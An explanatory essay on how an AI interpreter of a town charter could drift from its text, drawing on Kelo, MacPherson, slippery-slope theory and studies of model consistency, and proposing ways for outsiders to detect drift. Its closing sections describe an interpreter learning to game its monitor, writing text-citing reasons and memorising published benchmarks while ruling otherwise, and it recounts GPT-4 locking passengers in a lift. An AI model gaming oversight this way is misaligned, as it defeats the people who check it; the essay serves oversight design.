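The town's interpreter cited the flood ruling when it upheld the infection order, and it cited the infection ruling when it upheld the forecast order. Someone who carefully checked each ruling against the ones before it would have found no contradiction, and listing the factors in each case shows that there was none.

### Three rulings and a benchmark

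As before, G means that the danger is grave, I means that it is imminent in the ordinary sense, and L means that the confinement is long. F, which stood for food and beds in an earlier example, here means that someone has forecast a danger. In each case, the residents objected to the length of the confinement and lost.

| Case | Factors for confinement | Stated reason | Ranking the ruling adds |
|---|---|---|---|
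| Flood | G, I | {G, I} | {G, I} above {L} |
| Infection | G | {G} | {G} above {L} |
| Forecast outbreak | F | {F} | {F} above {L} |

These rulings could conflict only if one of them ranked {L} above something else, and none does, because the residents have never won. The record would stay consistent even if the interpreter upheld a fourth order because the residents were annoying, as long as someone accepted annoyance as a factor. Any record in which the same side wins every case is consistent, whatever reasons the interpreter gives.

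Counting the lack of imminence as a factor for the residents would not help. The infection ruling would then rank {G} above that factor and L together, which contradicts nothing either.

Meanwhile, the law has changed a great deal. After the infection ruling, a grave danger is enough to justify a long confinement, so imminence no longer matters when residents object only to the confinement's length. After the forecast ruling, a forecast is enough, and nobody has to show that the danger is grave or imminent.

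The clause lets the administrator confine residents *only* to prevent a grave and imminent danger, so every lawful confinement must meet that condition. A ruling that upholds an order holds that certain facts were enough. An interpreter can keep expanding what counts as enough without contradicting earlier rulings that upheld orders. A limit enters the record only when the administrator loses a case because of it.

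The townspeople could have set that limit themselves by agreeing, when they adopted the charter, on an invented case in which the interpreter must refuse a long confinement ordered for a danger that is grave but a year away. This is a benchmark case, one whose correct outcome people fix in advance and keep for later comparison. It contains G and L, and the residents win, so it ranks {L} above {G}. The flood ruling is compatible with the benchmark because the flood was imminent as well as grave. The infection ruling ranks {G} above {L}, so it would contradict the benchmark as soon as the interpreter issued it.

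These three rulings are consistent with one another, but one of them contradicts an answer the founders gave, so consistency does not imply fidelity to the text. Fidelity does not imply consistency either. If the charter leaves open whether an electronic tag "confines" a resident, an interpreter could say yes in one case and no in the next and stay within the text both times, though the second resident would have a fair complaint.

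A single benchmark can miss some departures from the text. The forecast ruling passes because the invented case did not involve a forecast. The method treats the forecast, F, as a different factor unless someone adds that it is a weaker one, so a forecast can succeed where a known and grave danger failed, which seems absurd. The interpreter could also have avoided the conflict in the infection case by adding a fact to its reason, such as the lack of a cure. It would then have had to explain what a cure has to do with imminence, which no one required of it in the original story.

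### Four ways that rulings can move

An interpreter's rulings can change while its stated reasons stay the same. Suppose it writes in every opinion that the danger was grave and imminent, but upholds orders responding to shallower and shallower floods. Someone who reads only the reasons will see the same sentence each year. She needs the river levels to notice the change, and if she takes them from the opinions, she is relying on the interpreter's own account of the facts.

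A change in interpretation is easiest to see when the interpreter openly revises its reasons. The interpreter might announce, for example, that it had misread "imminent" and would now accept any serious danger. Readers could easily date the change, although the new reading might still be wrong.

The infection and forecast rulings are consistent extensions, in which the interpreter applies an earlier reason a little more widely. A reader can see each step, but the interpreter does not state in any opinion how far it has moved in total, so the reader still has to compare the newest ruling with the clause.

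The last possibility is that the interpreter applies unchanged words to new facts. If a tank leaks at a new chemical plant in the town, the interpreter can uphold a confinement without changing the law, even if the drafters had never heard of the chemical. A reader might mistake this for drift because the kind of case is new. Mistaking drift for ordinary application is more worrying, because an interpreter that is extending its reasons will often say, and may believe, that it is only applying old words to new facts. The infection opinion took roughly that form.

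### "Public use" from Washington to New London

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". Those words have not changed since 1791. Nearly everyone agrees that the government may take land for a road, and that it may not take A's house simply to give it to B. The cases are hard when the land goes to another private owner but the public is supposed to benefit.

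*Berman v. Parker* (1954) concerned a plan to rebuild a poor district of Washington, D.C., where about 64 per cent of the homes were beyond repair. The owner of a department store pointed out that his building was in acceptable condition. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to consider the store separately from the plan. It treated the power to take property as as broad as the police power, a government's general power to legislate for public welfare.

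*Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984) concerned a state law that forced landlords to transfer land to their tenants in return for compensation. In Hawaii, 72 private landowners held 47 per cent of the land, and governments held most of the rest. The Court was again unanimous in upholding the law. Justice O'Connor wrote that a taking is valid if it is "rationally related to a conceivable public purpose".

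*Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) arose when New London, a struggling city in Connecticut, planned to redevelop 90 acres beside a new Pfizer research centre, adding a hotel, shops, offices and homes. Nine owners of fifteen properties refused to sell, including Wilhelmina Dery, who had lived in her house since her birth in 1918. Nobody claimed the houses were in poor condition. The Court upheld the takings by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that promoting economic development could not be distinguished in any principled way from the public purposes the Court had already accepted, and that more than a century of its case law dictated the answer.

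In her dissent, O'Connor argued that in both earlier cases the existing use of the land was doing harm, through slums in Washington and concentrated ownership in Hawaii, and that the takings served the public by ending that harm. On her account, those cases established that a public benefit and an existing harm together outweigh the owner's objection. *Kelo* required only the benefit, just as the infection ruling required only gravity and not imminence.

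The Court could have decided *Kelo* either way if only the facts and outcomes of the earlier cases bound it. If the stated reasons bound it as well, the city had a much better argument than the property owners, because the reason in *Midkiff* did not mention harm. O'Connor, who had written one of the two earlier opinions, conceded that the result followed in a sense from "errant language" in them.

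The charge of drift depends on whether the words "for public use" still limit what the government can take. O'Connor argued that they no longer realistically exclude any taking, because almost any lawful use of land brings the public some incidental benefit. Nothing, she said, would stop a city from replacing a cheap motel with a luxury hotel. Justice Thomas, in a separate dissent, thought the Court had gone wrong much earlier. He read "public use" to mean that the government must own the property or the public must have a legal right to use it. He argued that "use" has this narrow sense elsewhere in the Constitution, and that the drafters could have chosen the broader phrase "general Welfare" if they had wanted it. He traced the "public purpose" reading to an 1896 case about irrigation, which he said later cases had followed with little analysis.

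Stevens answered that many state courts in the nineteenth century had required actual use by the public, but gradually dropped the requirement because it was hard to decide how much of the public needed access, and at what price. The broader reading let legislatures respond to different local needs and still prohibited purely private transfers. On this view, the Court had developed a workable meaning for an old phrase, and *Kelo* was an ordinary application of it.

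After he retired, Justice Stevens (2011) argued in *Kelo, Popularity, and Substantive Due Process* that everyone in the case had relied on the wrong part of the Constitution. In his view, the Fifth Amendment requires payment but does not specify which reasons justify a taking. The rule against taking property from A to give it to B comes instead from the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, and judges had worked out its details case by case. If he is right, *Kelo* cannot have drifted from a limit in the words "public use", because those words never contained one. Thomas had already objected in *Kelo* that this kind of reading leaves the phrase without any effect. One can reply that the phrase merely describes the takings for which the government must pay, but that seems a strained way to defend the majority's result.

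The same lecture describes an error repeated through a chain of citations. The first footnote in *Kelo* cited an 1897 case to show that the Takings Clause applies to the states. Stevens found it "somewhat embarrassing" to admit that the 1897 opinion did not cite the Fifth Amendment. He knew of no later Supreme Court decision that explained how the clause came to apply to the states. None of the other opinions in *Kelo* had questioned the point.

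The critics have the better argument that the limit now excludes very little, but they disagree about when it disappeared. O'Connor thought the Court abandoned it in 2005, helped by phrases it had written in 1954 and 1984. Thomas thought the damage began in 1896. The history does not settle the matter. *Kelo v. City of New London* (2006), a commentary on the case, observes that Thomas and Stevens read some of the same history differently by relying on different cases. To date the drift, an outsider would first have to choose a reading of the clause.

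The public noticed in 2005, when the Court decided *Kelo*. Stevens thought it was the most unpopular opinion any member of the Court wrote during his 34 years there, a period that includes *Midkiff*. Many states passed laws restricting such takings, as the opinion had said they could. He attributed much of the anger to the sympathetic owners and to misunderstandings about Pfizer's role. He may be right. The broad reason had already been in print for decades, which suggests that people react more to who loses a case than to how broadly a court explains its ruling.

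### From a mail coach to a Buick

A line of cases about dangerous products moved at least as far, although most lawyers now regard the result as an improvement. *Reason and Precedent in the Law*, an essay on how judges reason from earlier cases, starts with *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842). An English mail coach broke down and permanently disabled its driver. He sued the contractor who had promised the Postmaster General to supply safe coaches. The court ruled against him because any duty to supply a safe coach came from that contract, and he was not a party to it.

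American courts followed this rule but soon met a case that made it look unjust. A New York druggist's business had labelled a jar of poisonous belladonna as extract of dandelion, and Mary Ann Thomas nearly died after taking it. She had no contract with the druggist because the jar had passed through two other sellers. In *Thomas v. Winchester*, the state's highest court allowed her claim. It reasoned that the druggist owed her a duty even without a contract because he had put human life in "imminent danger", and death or serious injury was the "natural and almost inevitable consequence" of the false label. The court distinguished the mislabelled poison from a carriage.

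Later courts had to decide what else was imminently dangerous. In 1870, the New York court said a cracked flywheel was not, partly because it had run for five years before it flew apart and killed someone. In *Devlin v. Smith*, a builder had nailed a ninety-foot scaffold together instead of lashing it with rope, and a painter fell to his death. The court said the case came fairly within the principle of *Thomas*.

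In *Torgeson v. Schultz*, a servant lost an eye when a bottle of carbonated water exploded. A physicist had tested 75 similar bottles and five burst, which is a serious risk but far from "almost inevitable". Judge Willard Bartlett allowed the claim. He quoted as the governing principle an English judge's broader sentence about dangerous things, which did not require the harm to be imminent or inevitable. Bartlett did not announce a change, but a careful reader could have noticed it by comparing the wording.

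The line of cases reached *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* in 1916. A wheel made of defective wood had collapsed while Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick. He had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick, so his case looked much like the coach driver's. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick liable. He wrote that a thing is dangerous if it is reasonably certain to put people in peril when made negligently. The exception for dangerous things now covered most of the cases that the original rule had excluded.

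Cardozo wrote that *Devlin* may have extended the rule in *Thomas*, and that "If so, this court is committed to the extension." He relied mainly on the facts and outcomes of the earlier cases. People injured by a scaffold and a coffee urn had won, although neither object is made to destroy anything, so the principle could no longer concern only poisons and weapons. He also wrote that the requirement of imminent danger had not changed, only the things to which it applied. He thus described an extension consistent with the earlier cases as applying the same words to new facts.

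Bartlett was the only dissenter, and Cardozo had cited Bartlett's opinion in *Torgeson* against him. Bartlett replied that the judge in *Devlin* had regarded the scaffold as inherently dangerous, since he would hardly have relied on *Thomas* otherwise. In Bartlett's view, Cardozo's principle might be logical, but it was not in the earlier cases. *Reason and Precedent in the Law* concludes that both judges looked for a principle that would explain why the earlier results were right, but Bartlett would not adopt one that contradicted what an earlier judge had expressly said.

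Bartlett was probably right about what the earlier judges had written, and Cardozo was right that their results no longer fitted the old rule. Cardozo's rule for manufacturers is plainly better. Under the original one, only a druggist could have sued over the mislabelled belladonna, and not the person who swallowed it. If anyone had kept the mail coach case as a benchmark, *MacPherson* would have failed it, but few people would now think that a reason to have decided *MacPherson* differently.

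But judges had made the rule in *Winterbottom* without a founding text, so other judges could change it, and a legislature that disliked the result could have changed the law by ordinary statute. The town's residents gave their interpreter no such power to change the meaning of "imminent". A person can therefore consistently admire *MacPherson* and object to the infection ruling, even though Cardozo and the interpreter argued very similarly.

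O'Connor in *Kelo* and Bartlett in *MacPherson* each dissented when their court extended an earlier opinion they had written. Once the court had adopted their reasoning, they could not control how far other judges extended it.

### Why small steps add up

People who make a slippery slope argument oppose a harmless-looking ruling because of what may follow. In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), Schauer called the ruling under discussion the instant case and the feared later one the danger case. Opponents concede, at least for the sake of discussion, that the instant case is acceptable, but claim that deciding it that way makes the danger case more likely. For the town, the instant case is the infection and the danger case is the forecast.

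The interpreter may not stop before the danger case. Schauer gave two reasons why a later decision-maker might go that far. The words that mark the boundary may be imprecise, or the people who apply them later may not fully understand the distinction the first decision-maker had in mind. Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* adds that one argument can make another more likely to succeed without logically requiring it.

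The law professor Eugene Volokh gives a broader account in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He counts as a slippery slope any case in which one decision materially raises the probability that other people will make a second decision that the first decision-maker opposes. Even when later judges could draw a line between the two decisions, the first can still lead to the second if they won't draw it.

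Sometimes the first reason covers the second case, and later judges extend it simply by following precedent. *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, an extract from the article posted on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, points out that supporters of the first decision can usually prevent this extension by giving a narrower reason. For example, a narrower flood opinion would have removed one argument for the infection ruling.

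A narrow reason may not stay narrow, because later judges can find the main idea more persuasive than the limit attached to it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* illustrates this with a hypothetical ruling that lets the government punish bigoted insults but no others. Later judges might accept that insults deserve little protection and see no good reason to stop at bigoted ones. Similarly, even if the interpreter had limited its infection ruling to people who were already infected, its successors might remember that waiting for a danger to become imminent is foolish and regard the limit as an accident of the first case.

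Tolerance of small changes is the mechanism that best fits the town. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, busy judges closely examine a decision that is far from the others and accept one that is close to them with little scrutiny. Journalists and scholars do much the same, since few people want to read that a court made a slight mistake. Judges also habitually present their rulings as fully within precedent, so they may understate, even to themselves, how much they have broadened a rule. An AI interpreter whose operator gives it the most similar earlier rulings would be in a comparable position, because it would compare each new case with the latest ruling and seldom with the first.

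Volokh also shows that a court can move from one rule to another without any of its members changing their mind. Suppose a panel of nine decides the town's confinement cases by majority vote, and its members rank three possible rules as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Imminent dangers only | Any serious danger | Imminent dangers and known infections |
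| 2 | Imminent dangers and known infections | Imminent dangers only | Any serious danger |
| 4 | Any serious danger | Imminent dangers and known infections | Imminent dangers only |

The panel's rule at first covers only imminent dangers. A proposal to extend it to any serious danger loses five to four, but a proposal to add known infections wins six to three. The first three members like the new rule least of all the options, because they think it arbitrary to treat infected people differently from others who pose the same risk. They therefore join the last four, and the panel extends the rule to any serious danger by seven votes to two.

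The two members in the middle row wanted a modest exception and ended up with the rule they liked least. Five of the nine members still prefer the original rule to the final one, but the panel cannot restore it if even one of those five feels bound by precedent.

None of this makes drift inevitable, and Schauer thought that people greatly exaggerate slippery slope arguments. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, applies his warning to taxation. A government with the power to tax income could in theory take all of it, but nobody needs to fear this because the government has no reason to do it. The town's administrator, by contrast, has a standing reason to ask for wider powers of confinement, which makes the slippery slope argument more credible there. But an interpreter that guarded against every possible later case might refuse confinements that the charter allows.

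The same mechanisms can produce changes that people welcome. In the mid-twentieth century, the Supreme Court extended its protection of political speech to entertainment, partly because it could not find a workable line between the two. It later extended that protection to much sexual material. Volokh thinks some of the justices who voted to protect entertainment might have hesitated if they had foreseen this later extension. Whether this was drift or development depends on what the First Amendment's words support, not on how the law changed.

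### When consistency protects a mistake

Suppose another resident catches the same infection ten years after the infection ruling. She will not be contagious for ten months, but the administrator confines her at once, and she objects to the length. The interpreter now believes the charter requires it to free her. The case contains G and L, so freeing her would require ranking {L} above {G}, but the infection ruling ranks {G} above {L}. A ruling that corrects the infection ruling would therefore fail the consistency test that the infection ruling passed.

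A strong objection to binding an interpreter to its own reasons is that doing so can entrench early mistakes. The interpreter issues its first rulings on a clause when it has seen the fewest cases and has no earlier ruling to contradict, so a mistake then is easy to make and hard to detect. Every later ruling that cites the mistake makes it look more settled. In *Kelo*, the majority treated the length of the line of cases as a reason to continue it, and Thomas complained that they had relied almost entirely on earlier decisions. An interpreter that decides thousands of cases a year could build a similar line in months. Requiring it to follow an earlier reason or explain the difference does not solve the problem, because the interpreter may withdraw a mistaken reason but does not have to.

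The usual reply is that a litigant may always invoke the text against precedent. Thomas wrote in *Kelo* that the Court should not hesitate to prefer the Constitution's original meaning to "a line of unreasoned cases" that had departed from it. In the town, a resident could likewise argue that a confinement violates the clause, however many rulings stood against her, and the interpreter would have to answer from the clause's words rather than just cite the infection ruling. The consistency test could include the same priority. A ruling that conflicts with a benchmark case would lose its force, and the interpreter could then free the resident without contradicting anything still in force.

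The reply has drawbacks, since people who plan around a settled meaning need it to stay settled. Adopting Thomas's reading of "public use" would cast doubt on more than a century of decisions about irrigation, mining and city planning. If the interpreter had to reconsider "imminent" afresh in every case, its published reasons would be of little use. A text also has to be fairly clear before anyone can use it against a precedent. Thomas and Stevens both appealed to the words of the Constitution but reached opposite conclusions about what those words required.

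These costs are lower if the interpreter departs from an earlier ruling only when the text does not permit that ruling. A resident could not overturn precedent merely because she prefers another permissible reading of "confine", but she could if she showed that earlier rulings had read "imminent" so broadly that it excludes nothing. People would still dispute which kind of case she had, but they would be arguing about what the charter permits.

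Courts sometimes correct themselves in this way. In 1981, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed Detroit to take Poletown, a working-class neighbourhood, so that General Motors could build a factory there. Twenty-three years later, in *County of Wayne v. Hathcock* (2004), the court overruled that decision, relying on what "public use" had meant when the people of Michigan ratified their constitution in 1963, but the residents of Poletown did not get their houses back.

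## What observers can detect from the accumulated record

The Michigan court took twenty-three years to correct its Poletown ruling, which was too late for anyone who had lived there. A resident of the town who is confined because of a forecast would want somebody to notice the interpreter's drift much sooner. How soon outsiders could notice depends on what they can examine. Everyone can read the published rulings and reasons. The charter might also let some outsiders test the interpreter on invented cases, or require the operator to keep an old copy of the interpreter running.

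### Checks that need no correct answer

A person who does not know how a case should come out may still know that two answers cannot both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a testing method on this idea. The tester chooses two inputs that are related in a known way, such as two suspects who are alike except that the second has a worse criminal record. She then specifies how the correct answers must be related, such as "if the second suspect should get bail, so should the first". If the system's answers violate that rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the tester does not know which.

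They applied this to bail decisions by GPT-3.5-turbo, using the records of 1,560 suspects. For each suspect they wrote ten variants with a better or worse record and changed nothing else. In 78 cases, or 5 per cent, the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse.

They also tested a smaller model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. A tester who looks for weak points will therefore find many more failures than one who picks cases at random.

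The models in these tests are now several generations old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. But Epstein (2026) found that two leading models of 2026 also changed some of their outcomes when they judged the same actions again, in *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint about AI referees in a wargame.

A system can pass one consistency check and fail another. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for forecasts and told it to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious contradictions between its forecasts for a question and its opposite fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but those between its forecasts for different wordings of one question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

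In the town, outsiders could ask the interpreter to rule on confinement for an infection that becomes contagious after ten months, then ten weeks, then ten days. An interpreter that upholds confinement at ten months but refuses it at ten days has made a mistake in at least one ruling. However, an interpreter that gives no weight to imminence would pass the check by upholding all three orders, so these checks reveal drift only if it affects some rulings more than others.

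The checks are more useful if a tester repeats them over time. Suppose that in its second year the interpreter freed a resident because the danger was too remote to justify confining her. In the interpreter's tenth year, a tester presents her case again with the danger even more remote. If the interpreter now upholds her confinement, one of the two rulings is wrong, and the interpreter has either changed or decided one of the rulings partly by chance.

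### Deciding the same cases again

If the operator has kept a frozen copy of the interpreter from its first year, outsiders can give the same cases to the frozen and current versions and count the disagreements. They have to decide which earlier rulings the frozen copy should read, because drift can come from the record as well as from the model. Even an unchanged model may uphold the forecast order once it has read the infection ruling.

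Running the old model twice would help to show whether precedent or retraining caused the change. If it refuses the forecast order after reading only the charter but upholds it after reading ten years of rulings, the accumulated precedents explain the change. If the old model refuses the order and the new model upholds it when both have read only the charter, retraining explains it. The town would need to know which, because overruling a bad precedent will not help if retraining caused the problem.

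A frozen copy keeps any mistakes it started with, and it has to stay unchanged. Epstein reran the wargame's two commercial models after six weeks, so the results could reflect changes the companies had made to them in between.

Models from other companies can also decide the cases again. A single disagreement with the interpreter means little, because reasonable readers may disagree about the case. But if the same outside models disagreed with the interpreter on 10 per cent of a fixed set of cases in its second year and on 25 per cent in its eighth, the town would have good reason to investigate.

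### What scholars can measure about human judges

Political scientists cannot preserve a Supreme Court justice unchanged to rule on later cases, so they have had to find other ways to compare justices across time. The Court heard different cases in 1960 and 2010, so a justice who sided with liberals half the time in one period may not have had the same views as a justice who did so in the other. Bailey (2007) addressed this problem in *Comparable Preference Estimates across Time and Institutions* by using information that links different periods and institutions.

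The Monkey Cage (2010), a political science blog, explains that these "bridge" observations include statements about past cases. Justice Thomas joined the Court long after *Roe v. Wade* but has said that the Court decided it wrongly, so a researcher can treat his statement roughly as a vote in the case and compare him with the justices who voted in 1973. President Obama's criticism of *Citizens United*, a campaign finance ruling, connects him to the Court in the same way. The data in *Bridge Ideal Points* (Bailey, 2021) include 84,115 votes by justices and 689,460 observations of members of Congress.

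Bailey has to rely on the opinions that people happen to express, and justices presumably comment more on famous cases than on ordinary ones. The town could get a much fuller set of bridges by running every old case through each new model.

In *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, Lee Epstein (not the wargame researcher), Martin and colleagues (2007) found that nearly all justices become more liberal or more conservative over time. They treated the opposite view as the conventional one, citing President George W. Bush's promise that his nominee Harriet Miers would have the same philosophy in twenty years' time. They concluded that the law can change even when no justice leaves the Court.

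The direction of drift varies. *Actors in the Judicial Process*, an online textbook, includes a study of justices associated with the Federalist Society, an organisation of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Those justices typically moved to the right, while other Republican nominees became more moderate. Outsiders watching an interpreter should therefore look for movement in either direction.

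These studies measure where justices fall on a political scale, not how far they are from the Constitution. A justice who becomes more liberal may be moving away from the text or back towards it, and observers cannot tell which from her votes alone.

### Benchmark cases and how to choose them

Observers can use benchmark cases to measure how far rulings have moved from the founding text itself. But the single benchmark about a danger a year away missed the forecast ruling, so the town would need a varied set of cases.

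Caputo describes a way to build such a set, which researchers developed to train AI models. They start with one case and have a language model vary a single feature, such as the age of a person using an internet service. People then say what should happen in each version. The townspeople could vary the number of days until a danger arrives and record where they think confinement stops being lawful.

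Caputo objects that experts choose which features to vary, so the method can miss features that matter to everyone else. If the town's experts varied the severity of the danger and the length of the confinement, but never how the administrator learned of the danger, the forecast ruling could pass every benchmark. The town could add a forecast case later, but by then people would know how the interpreter had ruled and which answer suited them.

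The most useful benchmarks are close to the limit of the clause but still clear to almost everyone. An interpreter would have to drift very far before it failed a benchmark about confining someone for singing, and people would disagree about the right answer to one about the electronic tag.

### Watching how the interpreter argues

Observers might see an interpreter's arguments change before its rulings change much. A purpose such as preventing danger covers more cases than the words "imminent danger", so an interpreter that increasingly reasons from purpose gives itself more freedom.

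German lawyers sort interpretive arguments by whether they rely on the meaning of a provision's words, its legal context, the legislator's intentions or the provision's purpose. Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, tested how well four language models can identify these arguments in decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. One legal researcher labelled sentences from 28 decisions to provide the correct answers. The models were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of true examples it finds. Out of a possible 100, their average was about 83 for arguments from wording and 71 for arguments from purpose.

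Ringe did not track the court over time, but cites researchers who have used language models to study the history of formalism in American and Czech courts. Outsiders could similarly plot, for each year, the share of the interpreter's arguments that appeal to the text's purpose.

Labelling errors would make any shift look smaller. Suppose a model correctly labels 80 per cent of arguments from purpose and wrongly gives that label to 10 per cent of other arguments. If the true share of arguments from purpose rises from 20 to 30 per cent, the measured share rises only from 24 to 31 per cent.

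Ringe also found that the models relied on superficial cues. They tended to label a sentence as an argument from wording because it contained *Wortlaut*, the German for "wording". An interpreter that keeps mentioning the charter's wording could therefore look faithful to it.

Even perfect labels would not have exposed the infection ruling, because it relied partly on a real argument from wording, about an ambiguity in the phrase "to prevent imminent danger." The forecast ruling would have been easier to spot because it relied on precedent without going back to the charter. Ringe's categories do not cover readings that a court takes from an earlier decision, so outsiders should count such rulings separately.

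Caputo proposes a more direct check on a ruling's reasoning, in which an AI trained on the relevant precedents would assess whether the judge's decision and reasons were a plausible extrapolation from them. The public would agree on the principles for the assessment beforehand, without knowing which side those principles would help. In another version, a classifier trained on the outcomes of past cases would check whether a new decision fits the trend.

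Such a check should catch a judge who suddenly ignores precedent. It would be much less useful in the town, where each ruling was a fairly plausible extension of the last. If the operator keeps adding new rulings to the training data, the checker will drift along with the interpreter. Outsiders could avoid this by training the checker only on the charter, the benchmark cases and early rulings they had reviewed. That checker would flag more legitimate developments, though, and Caputo notes that a checker has to allow for the ways law properly changes.

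### How many rulings it takes

An illustration with invented numbers shows how long outsiders might have to wait. Suppose the charter supports 30 per cent of the administrator's disputed claims that she may confine someone, and the interpreter now grants 40 per cent. Outsiders want a test that will detect this increase 80 per cent of the time and will raise a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time if nothing has changed. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power. The usual approximation for the number of rulings is:

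n = [(1.645 × √(0.3 × 0.7) + 0.842 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)]² ≈ 136

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting drift. If the interpreter decides 40 comparable cases a year, outsiders will need almost three and a half years to collect the 136 rulings. If they test for movement in both directions, they will need about 172.

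The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the charter supports exactly 30 per cent of the claims. If outsiders have to estimate that percentage from the interpreter's earlier rulings, they need about 281 rulings from each period.

Deciding the same cases twice is more efficient. Suppose the old and new versions of the interpreter decide the same cases, and 11 per cent change from a refusal to a grant while 1 per cent change the other way. The net increase is again 10 percentage points, and 12 per cent of the outcomes change in total:

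n = [(1.645 × √0.12 + 0.842 × √(0.12 − 0.1²)) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 72.1

Outsiders therefore need about 73 cases. The number is smaller because each case serves as its own comparison, so differences between cases no longer obscure the change. Outsiders can also use old or invented cases instead of waiting for new disputes, so they could probably finish the test in a day.

Observers can sometimes detect a departure from earlier reasons in a single ruling. Suppose the interpreter had written in the flood ruling that "imminent" means within fourteen days. In the infection ruling, it upholds a confinement for a danger ten months away. If it states both numbers truthfully, any resident can see that it has departed from its earlier definition.

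A numerical cutoff has drawbacks, since a flood due on the fifteenth day may be just as deadly as one due on the fourteenth. The interpreter's number might also misread the charter, and residents would then be enforcing a mistake. The drafters could avoid that problem by putting the number in the charter. The method also depends on honest facts, because an interpreter could describe a remote danger as a week away to uphold an order. Residents would need river gauges and medical records that the interpreter does not control.

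### Drift and ordinary disagreement

Readers of the same text often disagree from the start, so a disagreement between two AI models is not by itself evidence of drift. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured such disagreement by having five open models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules, adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about wanting only humanity's benefit, the figure was more than 85 per cent.

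He and colleagues also describe a conversation in which GPT-4 reached opposite results under the same laws. The model played a robot that operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. A passenger told it that the government had ordered everyone to stay where they were because of a deadly virus. When a couple then asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift. Later, told that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there might do more harm.

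To measure disagreement, He and colleagues use entropy, which is zero when all the readers agree and highest when they are evenly split:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

P(y) is the share of readers who give answer y. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is about 0.72 when five readers split four to one and about 0.97 when they split three to two. On the five most disputed rules, telling every model to use the same interpretive method usually lowered the average entropy, although some methods did not help with some rules. Outsiders who compare readers should therefore give them all the same method, because a change of method could otherwise look like a change in what the text allows.

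A more detailed text can greatly reduce disagreement. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, studied how AI models label harmful conversations for Cisco, a technology company. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations in every 1,000. With long definitions that settled many borderline cases, leading models disagreed on fewer than 3. When three models read the long definition of non-violent crime, they failed to agree on 84 conversations per 1,000, while three people reading the same document failed to agree on 301.

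The town's confinement clause has fourteen words, while Cisco's definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long. The town could write a long guide to the clause, and different models would probably then agree more often. But whoever wrote the guide would have done much of the interpreting. If that person read "imminent" too broadly, every model might make the same mistake.

An AI model can also rule differently on the same action when it is run again. In Epstein's wargame, the referee set a target for each of 378 player actions, and a die roll decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so only a different ruling could change an outcome. When a rulebook supplied a starting target that the AI referee could adjust, a second run of the same model changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes. When the model set the target itself, a second run changed 14 to 16 per cent.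 Using a different company's model raised that figure by only about 3 percentage points. The results come from nine games of a single exercise, and nobody knows which rulings were right.

This inconsistency makes drift harder to find. Suppose the interpreter changes 15 per cent of its outcomes by chance, half in each direction, and drift adds 10 points in the administrator's favour. Then 17.5 per cent of outcomes change in the administrator's favour and 7.5 per cent change against it, and outsiders need about 153 repeated cases instead of 73. Before comparing versions, they should run each one twice to estimate how much change to expect by chance. Asking each version several times and using its most common answer would also help.

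Outsiders should look at individual outcomes as well as totals. In the wargame, a panel of four AI models changed 40 outcomes compared with the rulebook, but the number of successful actions rose by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. Someone who tracked only how often the administrator won could miss a similar change in who was being confined.

### Reasons written to satisfy the monitor

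If the operator retrains the interpreter whenever a monitor complains, the training will favour opinions that attract fewer complaints, even if nobody intends to deceive. The interpreter may learn to mention the charter's wording often and to call every danger imminent. It may also learn the right answers to the published benchmark cases but still rule differently in real cases.

Outsiders can reduce this problem by paying less attention to what the interpreter writes and more to whom it lets the administrator confine. They could compare its rulings with river levels, hospital records and the number of days people spent confined. The interpreter could satisfy such a monitor only by freeing the people the charter protects, as the town wanted.

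They could also keep some of the benchmarks secret. If the founders wrote 200 cases, they might publish half to show residents what the charter meant and hold back the rest for testing. An interpreter that did well on the published cases and badly on the secret ones would probably have learned the answers but not the principle. Each secret case becomes less useful once the operator has seen it, so the town would have to use them sparingly. It would also need someone trustworthy to keep them.

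### Reviewers who share the interpreter's bias

AI models that review the interpreter may share its faults. When Berlin and Swanda checked for disagreement, they required models from different companies, because models from the same family have similar biases and may agree even when a text is unclear.

Using models from different companies may not be enough. He and colleagues tested five models from three companies, and all five tended on average towards broad readings. A panel of such models might unanimously approve the infection ruling. The town also cannot count on reviewers to warn it when they are unsure. In the wargame, the amount of disagreement within the panel did not predict which outcomes would change. In 1,511 individual rulings, no panel member reported a confidence low enough to count as "not sure".

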